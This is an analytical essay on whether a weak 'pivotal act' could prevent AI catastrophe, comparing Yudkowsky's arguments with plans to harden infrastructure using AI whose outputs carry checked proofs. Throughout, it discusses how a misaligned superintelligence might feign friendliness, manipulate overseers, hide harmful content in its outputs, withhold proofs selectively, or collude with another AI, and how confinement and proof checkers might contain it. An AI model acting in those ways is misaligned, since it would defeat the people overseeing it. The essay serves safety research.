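# Hardening infrastructure with verified AI, and the claim that no weak pivotal act is enough

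## The danger and the two proposed answers

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost every task, whose goals conflict with human survival or human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, traces the danger to three things. First, intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a more intelligent AI is not automatically a kinder one (orthogonality). Second, giving the right goals to an AI smarter than people is a hard technical problem, which MIRI thinks researchers are not on course to solve (alignment difficulty). Third, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, more ability and no interference (instrumental convergence). A standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It does not hate people, but it could turn their atoms into paperclips, and it has good reason to seem friendly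 until it is nearly certain of winning.

Even if one developer builds nothing dangerous, or builds a superintelligence that really is safe, everyone else still has the chips and the published methods. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) He doesn't derive either number, but his argument depends only on hardware and know-how continuing to spread, so that weaker and weaker groups reach the threshold. If all the big actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software halts worldwide.

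People who reject his remedy often accept this part. *Provably safe systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) is an early and unusually ambitious case for defence by mathematical proof. It notes that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. That model was far too weak to do so, but a laboratory's good intentions don't limit what other people do with a copy of its model.

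One answer is hardening, which means changing systems in advance so that attacks on them fail or do limited damage. Locks and firewalls are examples. The new proposal is to have AI do this work, at a scale human engineers could never manage, and to accept its output only with a checked mathematical proof of safety. "Verified AI" is shorthand for AI systems, or things made by AI, that people use only with such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro take up a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA and send out drones to spread it. In the hardened world that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, the DNA synthesiser does not run without a proof of safety, the drones do not take off, and the chips do not run programs that lack a certificate. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is trying out the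 software part, and its *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects with £22 million between them.

The other answer is to use a powerful AI once to stop every other dangerous project. Yudkowsky's usual example is using swarms of tiny machines to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power such an act would take, and he thinks every real candidate he knows of is outside the range of respectable political discussion. This approach requires building an AI that could kill everybody and getting it right the first time, which is why people look so hard for something milder.

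### Pivotal acts, strong and weak

The decisive step is a *pivotal act*, an action that changes the world enough to prevent others from building an AI that destroys it. *AGI Ruin* uses the term in roughly that sense. The older definition, from the *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, is less specific about the means and covers any action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". One of its examples is copying fifty human researchers into computers and running them ten thousand times faster than life, so that they have much more time to work on making AI safe. That would greatly improve the odds without in itself stopping any rival project.

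The entry defines "pivotal" narrowly and illustrates the definition with a deck of cards. Somebody deals until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a superintelligence that goes well and a black ace is one that goes badly. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that makes the dealing 1% slower falls far short. Curing cancer isn't pivotal either. The definition is narrow to stop researchers from defending whatever they already wanted to do as "relevant" to survival. This creates a problem for judging hardening, which consists of many partial improvements. If they are tested one at a time, they will probably all fail, whatever they add up to.

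In older texts, "pivotal" also covers disasters. An AI turning the galaxies into paperclips counted as a "pivotal event" because it settled the outcome. This left researchers without a precise term for actions that make things go well, so by late 2021 they had narrowed "pivotal" to good outcomes and kept "existential catastrophe" for bad ones. A LessWrong post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, traces the term to Arbital in 2015 and its spread to the release of MIRI's 2021 conversations. Its author thinks most people picked up the meaning from context and never read the Arbital entry.

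A *weak pivotal act* is a supposed pivotal act that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. Such an AI would be *passively safe*, meaning safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, not because its designers succeeded in making it refrain. Yudkowsky's example of passive safety is a sponge. His example of the opposite extreme is a nuclear core, which melts down unless its builders actively maintain the properties that keep it stable. He thinks any AI capable of a pivotal act would be like the nuclear core. He therefore claims that weak pivotal acts do not exist, because an AI strong enough to stop all the others is too strong to be passively safe.

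He makes the same argument in both editions of his list, but the wording differs. In the seventh point on LessWrong, he denies that there is any "pivotal weak act". In MIRI's edition the phrase is "pivotal weak use", although the eleventh point still has "Pivotal weak acts".

A pivotal act is supposed to end the *acute risk period*, the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) set out the idea in a fundraising appeal, reasoning backwards from a good future. It argued that humanity needs a stable period without time pressure to choose its long-run course well, and that it must first use some new technology to end the acute risk period. MIRI thought the most likely source of that technology was an aligned AGI with the minimum abilities needed for the job. LessWrong's short wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the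 term more broadly, to include any means of destroying civilisation, such as nuclear war. Under that definition, stopping every rogue AI project would not end the period.

### Testing and proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, always meets a stated requirement. For software, this means correct behaviour on every possible input (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026).

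Suppose a routine meant to sort numbers in ascending order drops one copy when a number occurs twice. A tester runs it on a thousand lists, each of ten whole numbers picked at random between one and a million. Only about one such list in 22,000 contains a repeat, so a thousand tests will miss the flaw about 96% of the time. The flaw may not matter much in everyday use, but an attacker deliberately looks for an input that breaks the routine, and here he only has to enter the same number twice.

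A proof starts from a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. For sorting, the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it occurred there. Without the second condition, a routine that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. Suppose the routine takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into the list built so far, just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. The list starts empty, so it is in order. If it is in order before a step, it is still in order afterwards and has gained exactly one number, the one being inserted. The result is therefore correct after any number of steps, so this short argument covers lists of every length, including those with repeats. For the flawed routine, the argument fails at the claim that the list has gained exactly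 one number, which shows the person attempting the proof where the fault is.

Security engineers want the same kind of proof for properties such as "nobody gets in without valid credentials". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that proof removes whole classes of flaw, while patching removes flaws one at a time. It adds that verification cannot eliminate all risks, largely because a proof covers only the system as modelled. The sorting proof, for example, assumes that the computer carries out each instruction correctly, and it offers no protection against someone who physically tampers with the machine.

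When a system acts on the physical world, a proof of its safety depends on a *world model*, a mathematical description of its environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* combines the world model with a safety specification, which describes the effects that people will accept, and a verifier, which supplies an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Approaches that use these three parts to give quantitative safety guarantees are called *guaranteed safe AI*. A world model is trivial to write for a sorting routine, but for a power grid or a living cell, writing one may well be the hardest part of the job.

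### Untrusted provers, trusted checkers

The hardening plan relies on the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line must either be an agreed starting point or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid proof can take great ingenuity or a lot of computation. Checking one only requires testing each line against the rules. The program that does this, called a *proof checker*, can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. It has 300 lines of code, so one competent person can read all of it.

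Nobody therefore needs to trust the source of a proof. The checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, in which case the theorem holds, whether the proof came from a careless student or a hostile superintelligence. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Tegmark and Omohundro turn this principle into a rule that AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof checker.

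That rule may be stricter than it needs to be. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents built checkers for the output of several kinds of solver (programs that search for answers to logical problems), one of them as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its kind. The checkers had machine-checked proofs, so users could rely on a small core that checks those proofs instead of trusting the checkers themselves. Some trust is always still necessary, in this case in that core, in compilers, in a few programs that read input, and in the specifications. The paper also warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. A checker can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is the theorem its users needed, and an AI trying to harm them would look for a specification like the one that the empty list satisfies.

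Long before the current plans, Arbital considered an AI confined so that it could output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. The entry rates it as not pivotal because nobody could see how to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable, though it allows that someone might find a spectacularly clever use. Hardening is arguably an attempt to identify such a use, with theorems about operating systems and control software in place of pure mathematics. Arbital's machine discards each proof after checking it, so hardly anything the AI made gets out. But under the hardening plan, people run the code that the AI wrote, and their safety depends on the specification having left nothing out.

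### Preventing, withstanding, gaining time

Advocates of either answer can mean three different things by success. *Preventing* means that nobody builds a dangerous AI. MIRI now asks governments to halt development to achieve this, and its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. *Withstanding* means that somebody builds a dangerous AI and the world survives. *Gaining time* means postponing the need for either.

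These are easy to confuse because one measure can serve several of them. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only certified programs, which is prevention. They also want biological laboratories and nuclear weapons locked against AI attack, which is withstanding, and they say that controlling chips and chip factories could limit the rate of progress at the frontier, which gains time. Evidence that one part works is not evidence that the others do. For example, a perfectly verified operating system might keep an intruder out of a hospital without stopping a laboratory elsewhere from training its next model.

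A plan's goal can also change. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of the ARIA programme she directs, Nora Ammann writes that in 2024 the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 she judged timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient, which is much closer to withstanding the danger.

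Yudkowsky moves between two of the goals. Within a few lines of *AGI Ruin*, he asks for something that stops any other AGI from "destroying the world" and for something that stops any other AGI from "coming into existence". A world that could withstand a misaligned superintelligence would meet the first goal but not the second. He would presumably reply that no such world is achievable, since he expects a superintelligence to win any conflict outright. The two goals are equivalent if he is right about that, but otherwise hardening could meet the first without preventing other AGIs from being built.

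Even a pivotal act may only gain time. Arbital's list of candidates includes preventing all hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", and MIRI wanted the acute risk period over so that people could think without hurry. Defensive technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones (one version is called d/acc), can also gain time, in smaller amounts and with less violence. Ten extra years might be plenty if researchers can learn to build a safe superintelligence in that time, but would help little if the work takes fifty.

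## Why a weak act is said not to be enough

Yudkowsky's denial that weak pivotal acts exist is the end of an argument whose steps lie scattered over points 4 to 9 and point 11 of *AGI Ruin*. He wrote the list as a series of separate complaints, so anyone who wants to test the argument has to assemble it first. It comes to four premises:

1. The ability to build an AI that destroys the world spreads from the leading developer to weaker and weaker groups.
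2. If the leader builds only a weak, safe system, that does nothing to stop the groups behind it.
3. Stopping them takes great power, because they will resist and are roughly as capable as whoever tries to stop them.
4. No AI with that much power is safe merely because it is weak.

If all four are true, the leading developer has to run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on its design to keep it from doing so.

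Yudkowsky calls the problem with weak systems the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. In MIRI's edition of the list, he complains that people keep asking why they can't use AI only for some task that seems safe. He replies that the task sometimes turns out to need very powerful thinking. More often, he says, the task really is safe, but doing it won't stop another lab (his usual example is Facebook's) from destroying the world six months later.

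His case that great power rules out passive safety rests on two observations about how AI systems learn. The first is that abilities carry over to similar tasks, so nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. The second is that developers normally let a system fail at a task millions of times until it improves. That works for the board game Go, but not for nanotechnology, where every failure is expensive, or for an attack on the world's chips, where people would notice the first attempt. The AI would have to succeed at something far from anything it had practised, and a system that can do that can presumably do many other things that nobody has tested.

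### Three conditions and a gauge

A weak pivotal act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be passively safe. The act must be strong enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And the act must be something people can't already do without AI, since otherwise they should do it now.

The argument depends heavily on the requirement that people really need the AI. Yudkowsky says people can't solve the problem today because their opponents are as capable as they are. So they must want the AI to find something they could not have worked out themselves, and an AI that can outthink its makers about how to defeat other people is not obviously weak.

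He uses burning all the world's GPUs to gauge how strong an act must be, and asks how any alignment proposal could be used to align a system capable of that. He thinks many proposals fail this test because the system either couldn't do the job or, if it could, would be hard to align. He considers burning GPUs a poor real plan, since tiny machines would have to find chips in a very complicated open environment, which makes the AI needlessly hard to align. He also has a slightly comic reason for keeping the example a little too strong. If burning the GPUs were the smallest act that worked, it would be the right answer, and he could no longer say that he doesn't advocate it.

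However, the gauge assumes opposition, since it measures the power needed to overcome people who resist. Installing a verified operating system in a hospital that wants one takes a great deal of work but doesn't require overcoming anyone, so it's hard to say where it belongs on the gauge.

### Three candidates

As an example of a proposal that is too weak, Yudkowsky describes releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to supply scientifically literate arguments about everything. A chatbot like that is about as safe as AI gets, and people couldn't write that many replies themselves. He says it would be "cool", but it would not stop anyone from building anything.

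The GPU-burner fails on safety instead. It would stop the other developers, and nobody can build it today. But its operators would have allowed it to make nanotechnology, and the abilities it needed for that would also let it kill everyone.

The third candidate is an AI that rewrites the world's important software, with a checked proof for every program. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss it in the list, so the verdict here comes from applying his conditions. The job clearly needs AI, but for a different reason than the one he gives. Engineers know in principle how to write a verified program, but they lack the time to do it for everything. His argument that the AI must be thinking of things its makers couldn't think of applies badly here, because the shortage is of labour.

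Whether the AI would be passively safe depends on how capable it has to be, a harder question discussed again below. We can test whether verified software is strong enough against the list's own examples of AIs that have reached a lethal level. One can design a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a human to put the ingredients together. Another builds something smarter than itself on machines it has hacked. A third treats the people who talk to it as machinery it can manipulate. Verified software would block the hacking and probably the unauthorised access. On its own it still fails the test, because it would do little about an AI whose owner has given it an internet connection and a budget, or one that persuades people to help. Yudkowsky's favourite takeover story, for example, relies on mail-order DNA and a bribed or deceived helper.

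Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, which run only certified programs, would come much closer to being enough. If every advanced chip in the world had such a lock, nobody could train a dangerous system on one without a certificate. But the developers who most need stopping would have to accept the locks, and proving that the locks work would not force them to. Governments would have to do that by law, and people can try to pass and enforce such a law without waiting for AI. The version of hardening that might be strong enough is therefore largely an international halt enforced by the chips.

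### The oracle that proves theorems

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an older page first published on Arbital and now hosted on LessWrong, describes an attempt to make an AI about as safe as possible. It is a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is the usual set of starting assumptions for mathematics.

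Bob first objects that an AI that only answers questions is less useful than one that acts in the world, so it should be much safer to make up for this. Being only 0.01% safer would not justify the lost usefulness. Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob worries about what the AI might do with stray radio waves. She adds three layers of simulation, and he points out that the AI can still manipulate the person who reads the answers. She limits the answers to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies is better for getting humanity out of danger. Bob replies that a hostile AI could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI.

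Alice finally stops trying to ask the AI about the world and proposes the machine that Arbital rated as not pivotal, which only proves theorems chosen in advance. A verifier reports a 0 or a 1 and is then destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this might work but objects that the machine is now useless. When Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, Bob asks how that will save the world.

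His evidence is MIRI's own research, which consisted mostly of thinking up theorems. The researchers rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted proved. He guesses that if they had owned the box all along, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by only a week or a month. When Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems as well, Bob fears that it will hide something deadly in the suggestion.

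Software engineers are in a better position than MIRI's mathematicians were, because they know which theorem they want proved for every important program, namely that it meets its specification. So the box could be of some use even in its strictest form. Engineers would feed in a program written by people and learn from a single bit whether it was correct. A hostile AI could still withhold proofs to choose which programs seemed impossible to prove correct.

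Most existing programs have flaws, so the theorem is false for them and the box outputs 0 without showing where the flaws are. To get repaired programs, engineers have to let code written by the AI out of the box, giving up some of the confinement that made Bob agree to it.

### A failed search

In the seventh point of his list, Yudkowsky infers that there is no weak pivotal act from the fact that nobody has named one, and adds that there is no reason why one should exist. In the eleventh, he says more cautiously that nobody knows of one, and "not for want of people looking". He is more modest still in the preface, where he says that none of the list is about what is impossible in principle, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

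Yudkowsky's case rests on a failed search for a weak pivotal act and on a general reason to expect failure, which is that anything strong enough to stop everyone is strong enough to be dangerous. This doesn't prove that such an act is impossible. The general reason also has exceptions if it is read as a rule about ability, because superhuman skill at one narrow task can be passively safe. AlphaFold 2, which Yudkowsky himself mentions, predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, and nobody has to stop it from seizing power. AlphaFold can't stop rival developers, so it doesn't refute him, but it means that his case depends mostly on how much power, and what kind, is needed to stop them.

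Yudkowsky's best reply to the suggestion that someone may yet find a weak act is in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one of MIRI's 2021 conversations. It is an edited transcript of a September online chat in which the other participants are anonymous. He says that even several major governments, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it, couldn't keep somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later. He does advise people to prepare for an unknown "miracle" that proves some part of his picture of the world wrong. But he wants to see how a plan leads to victory, and he complains that one proposal amounts to reasoning that something must be done and this is something.

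That seems a fair demand, and advocates of hardening should meet it. It's a good reason not to rely entirely on somebody discovering a brilliant trick. It's a weaker argument against a huge programme of fairly ordinary engineering, because the people who searched and failed were looking for a trick.

### One act, one actor

In the sixth point, Yudkowsky asks for an AI that can do "some single very large thing" while few groups, or only one, have AGI. Readers may object that he assumes a single hero performing a single act.

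The complaint about the lone hero mostly fails. In the 2021 chat, a participant asks why a handful of cooperating projects couldn't build an aligned AGI and use it to hold off the rest. Yudkowsky answers that aligning an AI powerful enough for that is too hard to finish in the time available, however well the projects cooperate. He expects DeepMind to build AGI first and another group to follow a year later, unless someone steals the code at once. If the second group is Anthropic, he can imagine it holding back. Two years on, he expects the technology to reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies that copy it from one another. Even if three groups restrain themselves, he expects the fourth not to.

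The outcome depends on the least careful group, so the risk rises quickly as the number of groups grows. Suppose each group independently has a 90% chance of doing no harm (the figures are illustrative, not his). The chance that none of them does harm is about 59% with five groups and about 35% with ten.

However, much of the spread in this story happens by theft, which verified software could make harder. Laboratories with secure computers would keep their lead longer, at least until others worked out the same methods. Yudkowsky would answer that secrecy usually starts too late. If a laboratory publishes freely until the last few months, its rivals can catch up with only about three more months of work, without stealing anything.

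The complaint about relying on a single act is stronger. In his account, the fourth group releases its AI into a world that the first three have done nothing to prepare. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano have both proposed routes made of many smaller steps. Commenters make similar proposals in response to Yudkowsky (2026), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a post of 4 May on why humanity gets only one chance with artificial superintelligence (ASI). One lists "hardening the world" among the things people can do with weaker AIs before the dangerous ones arrive, and expects this to change the odds of catastrophe substantially. Another, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writes that layers of redundancy and monitoring can turn an attempt that must succeed into one that people survive if it fails.

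One good reply, made in the post itself, is that many measures can still add up to a single try. France began the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, in 1929. It also reformed its army and planned for the likely German invasions. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected difficult terrain to delay them. That invasion was France's only chance to find out whether its measures were enough.

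Several commenters dispute the history, saying that the Maginot Line was meant to push the Germans into one decisive battle, mostly in Belgium, and that it did so, but the French army lost the battle. If they are right, the comparison counts more strongly against hardening than the popular version does, because the fortifications worked and France fell anyway. It doesn't follow that preparation is pointless. Christiano had earlier accused Yudkowsky of sliding from "you must succeed on the first critical try" to "you can't learn anything before it", but the post makes clear that Yudkowsky means only the first. They still disagree about how much preparation is worth, which historical analogies can't measure.

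### Safety by checking

This argument assumes that an AI is safe only if it is weak or aligned. Checked proofs seem to offer another option, because nobody has to trust whatever produced them.

Yudkowsky anticipated something like this in the thirtieth point of MIRI's edition, where he says an AGI can't produce any output that people could check and then safely use to save the world. He calls such an output another form of the weak pivotal act that doesn't exist. He argues that a plan better than anything people could devise will use facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't foresee everything it will do. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

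This argument is persuasive for plans that act on the world but not for proofs, because a proof checker doesn't have to understand the proof or foresee anything. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at "logical tic-tac-toe", where the rules are simple and complete. Proof checking is much closer to tic-tac-toe than to air conditioning. He also warns against using one AI to check another, since the two might make a deal that harms humanity, but a 300-line checker has no goals and so can't make deals.

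He also says there is no known case in which developers can train a safe level of ability, in a safe setting where they can easily make millions of attempts, and then use it to save the world. Theorem proving offers such a setting, because a failed proof harms nobody and a checker can reliably verify each attempt. But there is still no known way to use the resulting ability to save the world.

He is scathing about the use of mathematics for safety in general. In a footnote to the 2026 post he writes that mathematics cannot, even in principle, prove an AI safe, and that MIRI knew this from the start. His best illustration is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce eleven months without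 gravity on the ground. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve and built up during those months, then exploded when the engine restarted.

One commenter defends the footnote by pointing out that some people do want to prove AI safe, linking to the LessWrong post *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. The commenter worries that readers will mistake MIRI for part of that camp. Another thinks Yudkowsky goes too far, and would want any sane project to verify at least a critical core of a superintelligence's code. That commenter compares this to cryptography, where people prove a protocol secure under certain assumptions and then work hard to make the real system satisfy them.

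This dispute is about proofs that the AI itself is safe. The first step of the hardening plan requires proofs about the programs the AI writes, which are much easier, and the footnote gives no reason to doubt that they are possible. The Mars Observer becomes relevant later, when the proofs are about a power station or a DNA synthesiser and depend on a model of the physical world.

Even if the finished software is safe, the AI that writes its proofs may be dangerous to run. In a note at the head of the 2021 transcript, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI puts really good programming and theorem proving "a hair's breadth" from full AGI. If so, an AI able to rewrite the world's software would be passively safe only briefly, or not at all. Five years later, this looks too pessimistic about the easier work, though it may still be right about the harder work. AI agents have built checkers with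 machine-checked proofs, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reported, and their users did not have to solve alignment first.

The other worry is that a system that is safe at one size may not be safe at another. Yudkowsky expected the world to be ended by an AI that becomes more capable with more computing power, and he imagined a thief running the stolen code with the limits raised. Even a laboratory that used an excellent theorem prover responsibly would have built something worth stealing. Checking the prover's proofs gives people who use the resulting software a kind of safety that doesn't depend on the prover being weak or aligned, but the people who run the prover still have to rely on it being weak, well confined, or aligned.

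### The turn to a halt

In 2021 Yudkowsky had little hope of stopping AI development. When a participant in the chat asked whether it would help to stir up public fear of AGI research, he replied that this might bring a delay of three months, or perhaps two years, and asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end". He also thought officials might use the fear to argue that their own government should build AGI first. Another participant said that public opposition had surely slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had steered that reaction, and that it had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and driven the science abroad. He had written fiction about a world that halted progress in computing and made its powerful computers in one hidden base, but he said Earth "was never going to go down that route".

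In its post *The Problem*, MIRI now presents not building superintelligence at all as the main way to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and MIRI has since published a draft international agreement. The book and the draft agreement aim to prevent superintelligence from being built, rather than to harden the world against it afterwards. In April 2026 Yudkowsky published a post titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

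This is less of a reversal than it looks. The list already stated that a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software, everywhere, would remove the time limit. If no weak act is strong enough and no strong act is safe, the remaining option is an act that people can carry out without AI. His premises can stay the same, but he is now willing to call for more political action. The difficulty he saw in 2021 remains, because the people a halt would have to stop still don't want to stop.

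A commenter on the 2026 post argues that a ban is itself a plan that gets only one try. The commenter says that China could hide data centres, and that North Korean hackers could take over a popular online game and combine the players' GPUs into one enormous computer. The commenter would rather take a chance on Anthropic. Even on MIRI's terms, verified software could help by making it much harder to hijack millions of home computers, or to steal a trained model from a laboratory that had agreed to lock it away, though it can't find a hidden data centre.

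Yudkowsky may also be open to a milder success than burning all GPUs. Another commenter asks him about the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which would consist of many AI copies working at the level of brilliant people. Yudkowsky, evidently replying himself, says that such a country would count as a victory if it could stabilise the Earth and was smart enough to notice when it couldn't align its successor. This would not be a weak act, since so many geniuses would be dangerous if their goals were wrong. But he asks them only to make the world stable, and doesn't say how they would do it.

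## How verified AI is meant to make the world defensible

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, wrote the most detailed plan for stabilising the world with AI that nobody has to trust. In early 2024, as the first director of the Safeguarded AI programme, he wrote the thesis setting out what ARIA hoped to achieve. He described how to build AI systems with proofs of safety, and argued that rival developers might agree to use powerful AI only in this way until the world was safe.

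Davidad had sketched the idea in December 2022 under the name Open Agency Architecture. In an "open agency", separate AI systems do separate parts of a job, and people can inspect what passes between them. AI would help build a detailed model of the world, people would agree on what must never happen in it, and a powerful AI would act only after somebody had proved that it would stay within those limits. He already hoped that this would end the acute risk period.

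### From a world model to a running system

Medical devices are on davidad's list of possible applications, and an AI that controls an insulin pump can serve as an example. The work starts with the world model, which would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and how far off the sensor can be. Developers fine-tune several copies of a general-purpose AI model, training each one further for a particular job. One copy questions scientists, another reads research papers and another works from measurements. Each proposes small changes to the world model, and people review every change before it is added. They have to be careful because the proof will assume the world model is correct and can't reveal a mistake in it.

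ARIA wants a common language for these models so that people can combine them. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model could then change electricity demand in a grid model. The language must also represent both uncertainty that engineers can quantify, such as how often a sensor fails, and uncertainty that they often can't, such as what an attacker will do. Davidad therefore asks for a guarantee that covers a family of starting conditions. Under every one of them, the probability of an unsafe outcome must stay below an agreed limit, even if an attacker chooses the worst one.

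Next comes the specification. Another copy of the AI helps groups of people discuss which risks they will accept, and turns their answers into mathematics. Davidad gives this example of the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\Big(\exists v{:}V\;\; \text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)\big)\;\wedge\;\neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)\big(\text{WorldModel}(S\mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega)\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

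*S* is the place in the world model where the controller goes. Each ω is one complete way that all the unknowns, such as what the patient eats and when the sensor fails, could turn out, and Ω specifies how likely each ω is. Given a controller and an ω, the world model produces a single course of events. Harmed(*v*) is true if person *v* comes to harm in that course of events, under whatever definition of harm people have agreed on.

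The formula compares two courses of events for the same ω, one with the AI in control and one in which the controller does nothing. The statement inside it is true if at least one person (∃*v*) comes to harm in the first and (∧) does not (¬) in the second. 𝔼 is the average over all the ways things could turn out. Because the statement counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, its average is the probability that it is true, which must be less than 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

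Suppose there are a million equally likely ways for the unknowns to turn out. In 300 of them the patient comes to harm with the AI in control, but in 220 of those he would have come to harm anyway. Only the other 80 count, which is a probability of 0.00008, so the controller passes.

A controller that never does anything passes automatically, so the workflow also needs a specification of success at the task. The example formula is also too weak for the insulin pump. A patient who depends on insulin comes to harm if the pump does nothing, so the formula permits almost any harm the AI does to him. The same is true of other systems that people can't leave idle, such as power grids. For these systems, it would make more sense to compare the AI with the existing controller.

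The formula also treats an accident that kills one person as being as bad as one that kills everybody, since both have at least one victim. And the limit applies to a single system. If 10,000 independent systems each had a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. Davidad offers the formula only as an illustration, but people would presumably want a much stricter limit for anything that could cause a catastrophe.

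Once the specification is settled, a strong AI trains a controller and searches for a proof that the controller meets it. Davidad limits the AIs that help with modelling to roughly human ability but allows the controller and the proof search to far exceed it. This makes sense because people have to judge the world model themselves, whereas a program checks the proof.

When chance is involved, one way to prove safety is to find a danger score, a rule that gives every possible state of the pump and patient a number that is zero or more. Suppose the AI finds a score that is at least 1 in every unsafe state, is at most 0.0001 at the start, and never rises on average from one moment to the next under this controller. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most one in 10,000. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most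 a one in 10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000. If his chance were higher, he could come out ahead on average by stopping when he reached that amount. Mathematicians call this kind of danger score a supermartingale, and a relative of it is on davidad's list of useful proof methods. Finding the score may take superhuman ingenuity, but the checker only has to confirm that it meets the conditions in every state. There may be infinitely many states, so the proof has to divide them into a finite number of regions and deal with each region as a whole.

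The checker then accepts or rejects the proof. If the proof is rejected, the checker returns an error message or an example where the controller fails, and the AI tries again. Only a controller with an accepted proof goes into use.

Large neural networks are hard to prove anything useful about in advance, so Davidad describes a method that relies on a simple backup controller. Before each action, a verifier must show that the backup could very probably still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't show this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already shown that it can cope. As with the sorting routine, the proof goes step by step, so it covers any number of actions. A monitor also compares the sensor readings with what the world model allows, in case the real patient does something the model left out.

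A later edition of the thesis relaxed the standard of proof to also allow some estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that the method included a deliberate search for bad cases. ARIA wanted to try the workflow in fields where scientists broadly agree on how things work, can measure what matters and can predict what will happen. Such fields are sensible choices for a demonstration, but a misaligned superintelligence would have good reason to attack through the parts of the world that people model badly.

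### Why rivals might agree to wait

A safe insulin pump doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. But Davidad hoped that a few successful demonstrations would persuade scientists around the world that developers can use frontier AI solely inside systems with quantitative guarantees. They would also be persuaded that, in less than 15 years, such systems could defend humanity against rogue AIs well enough to make the risk acceptable. In the meantime, the systems would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. After that, it would be safe to use superhuman AI without the restrictions.

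If scientists accepted all this, he argued, rival developers would find it in their own interest to agree to the plan. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats this change in incentives as a key motive for the project. The claim about rogue AIs has the least support. ARIA called defence against them "one eventual application" of the technology, but it proposed demonstrations in areas such as supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

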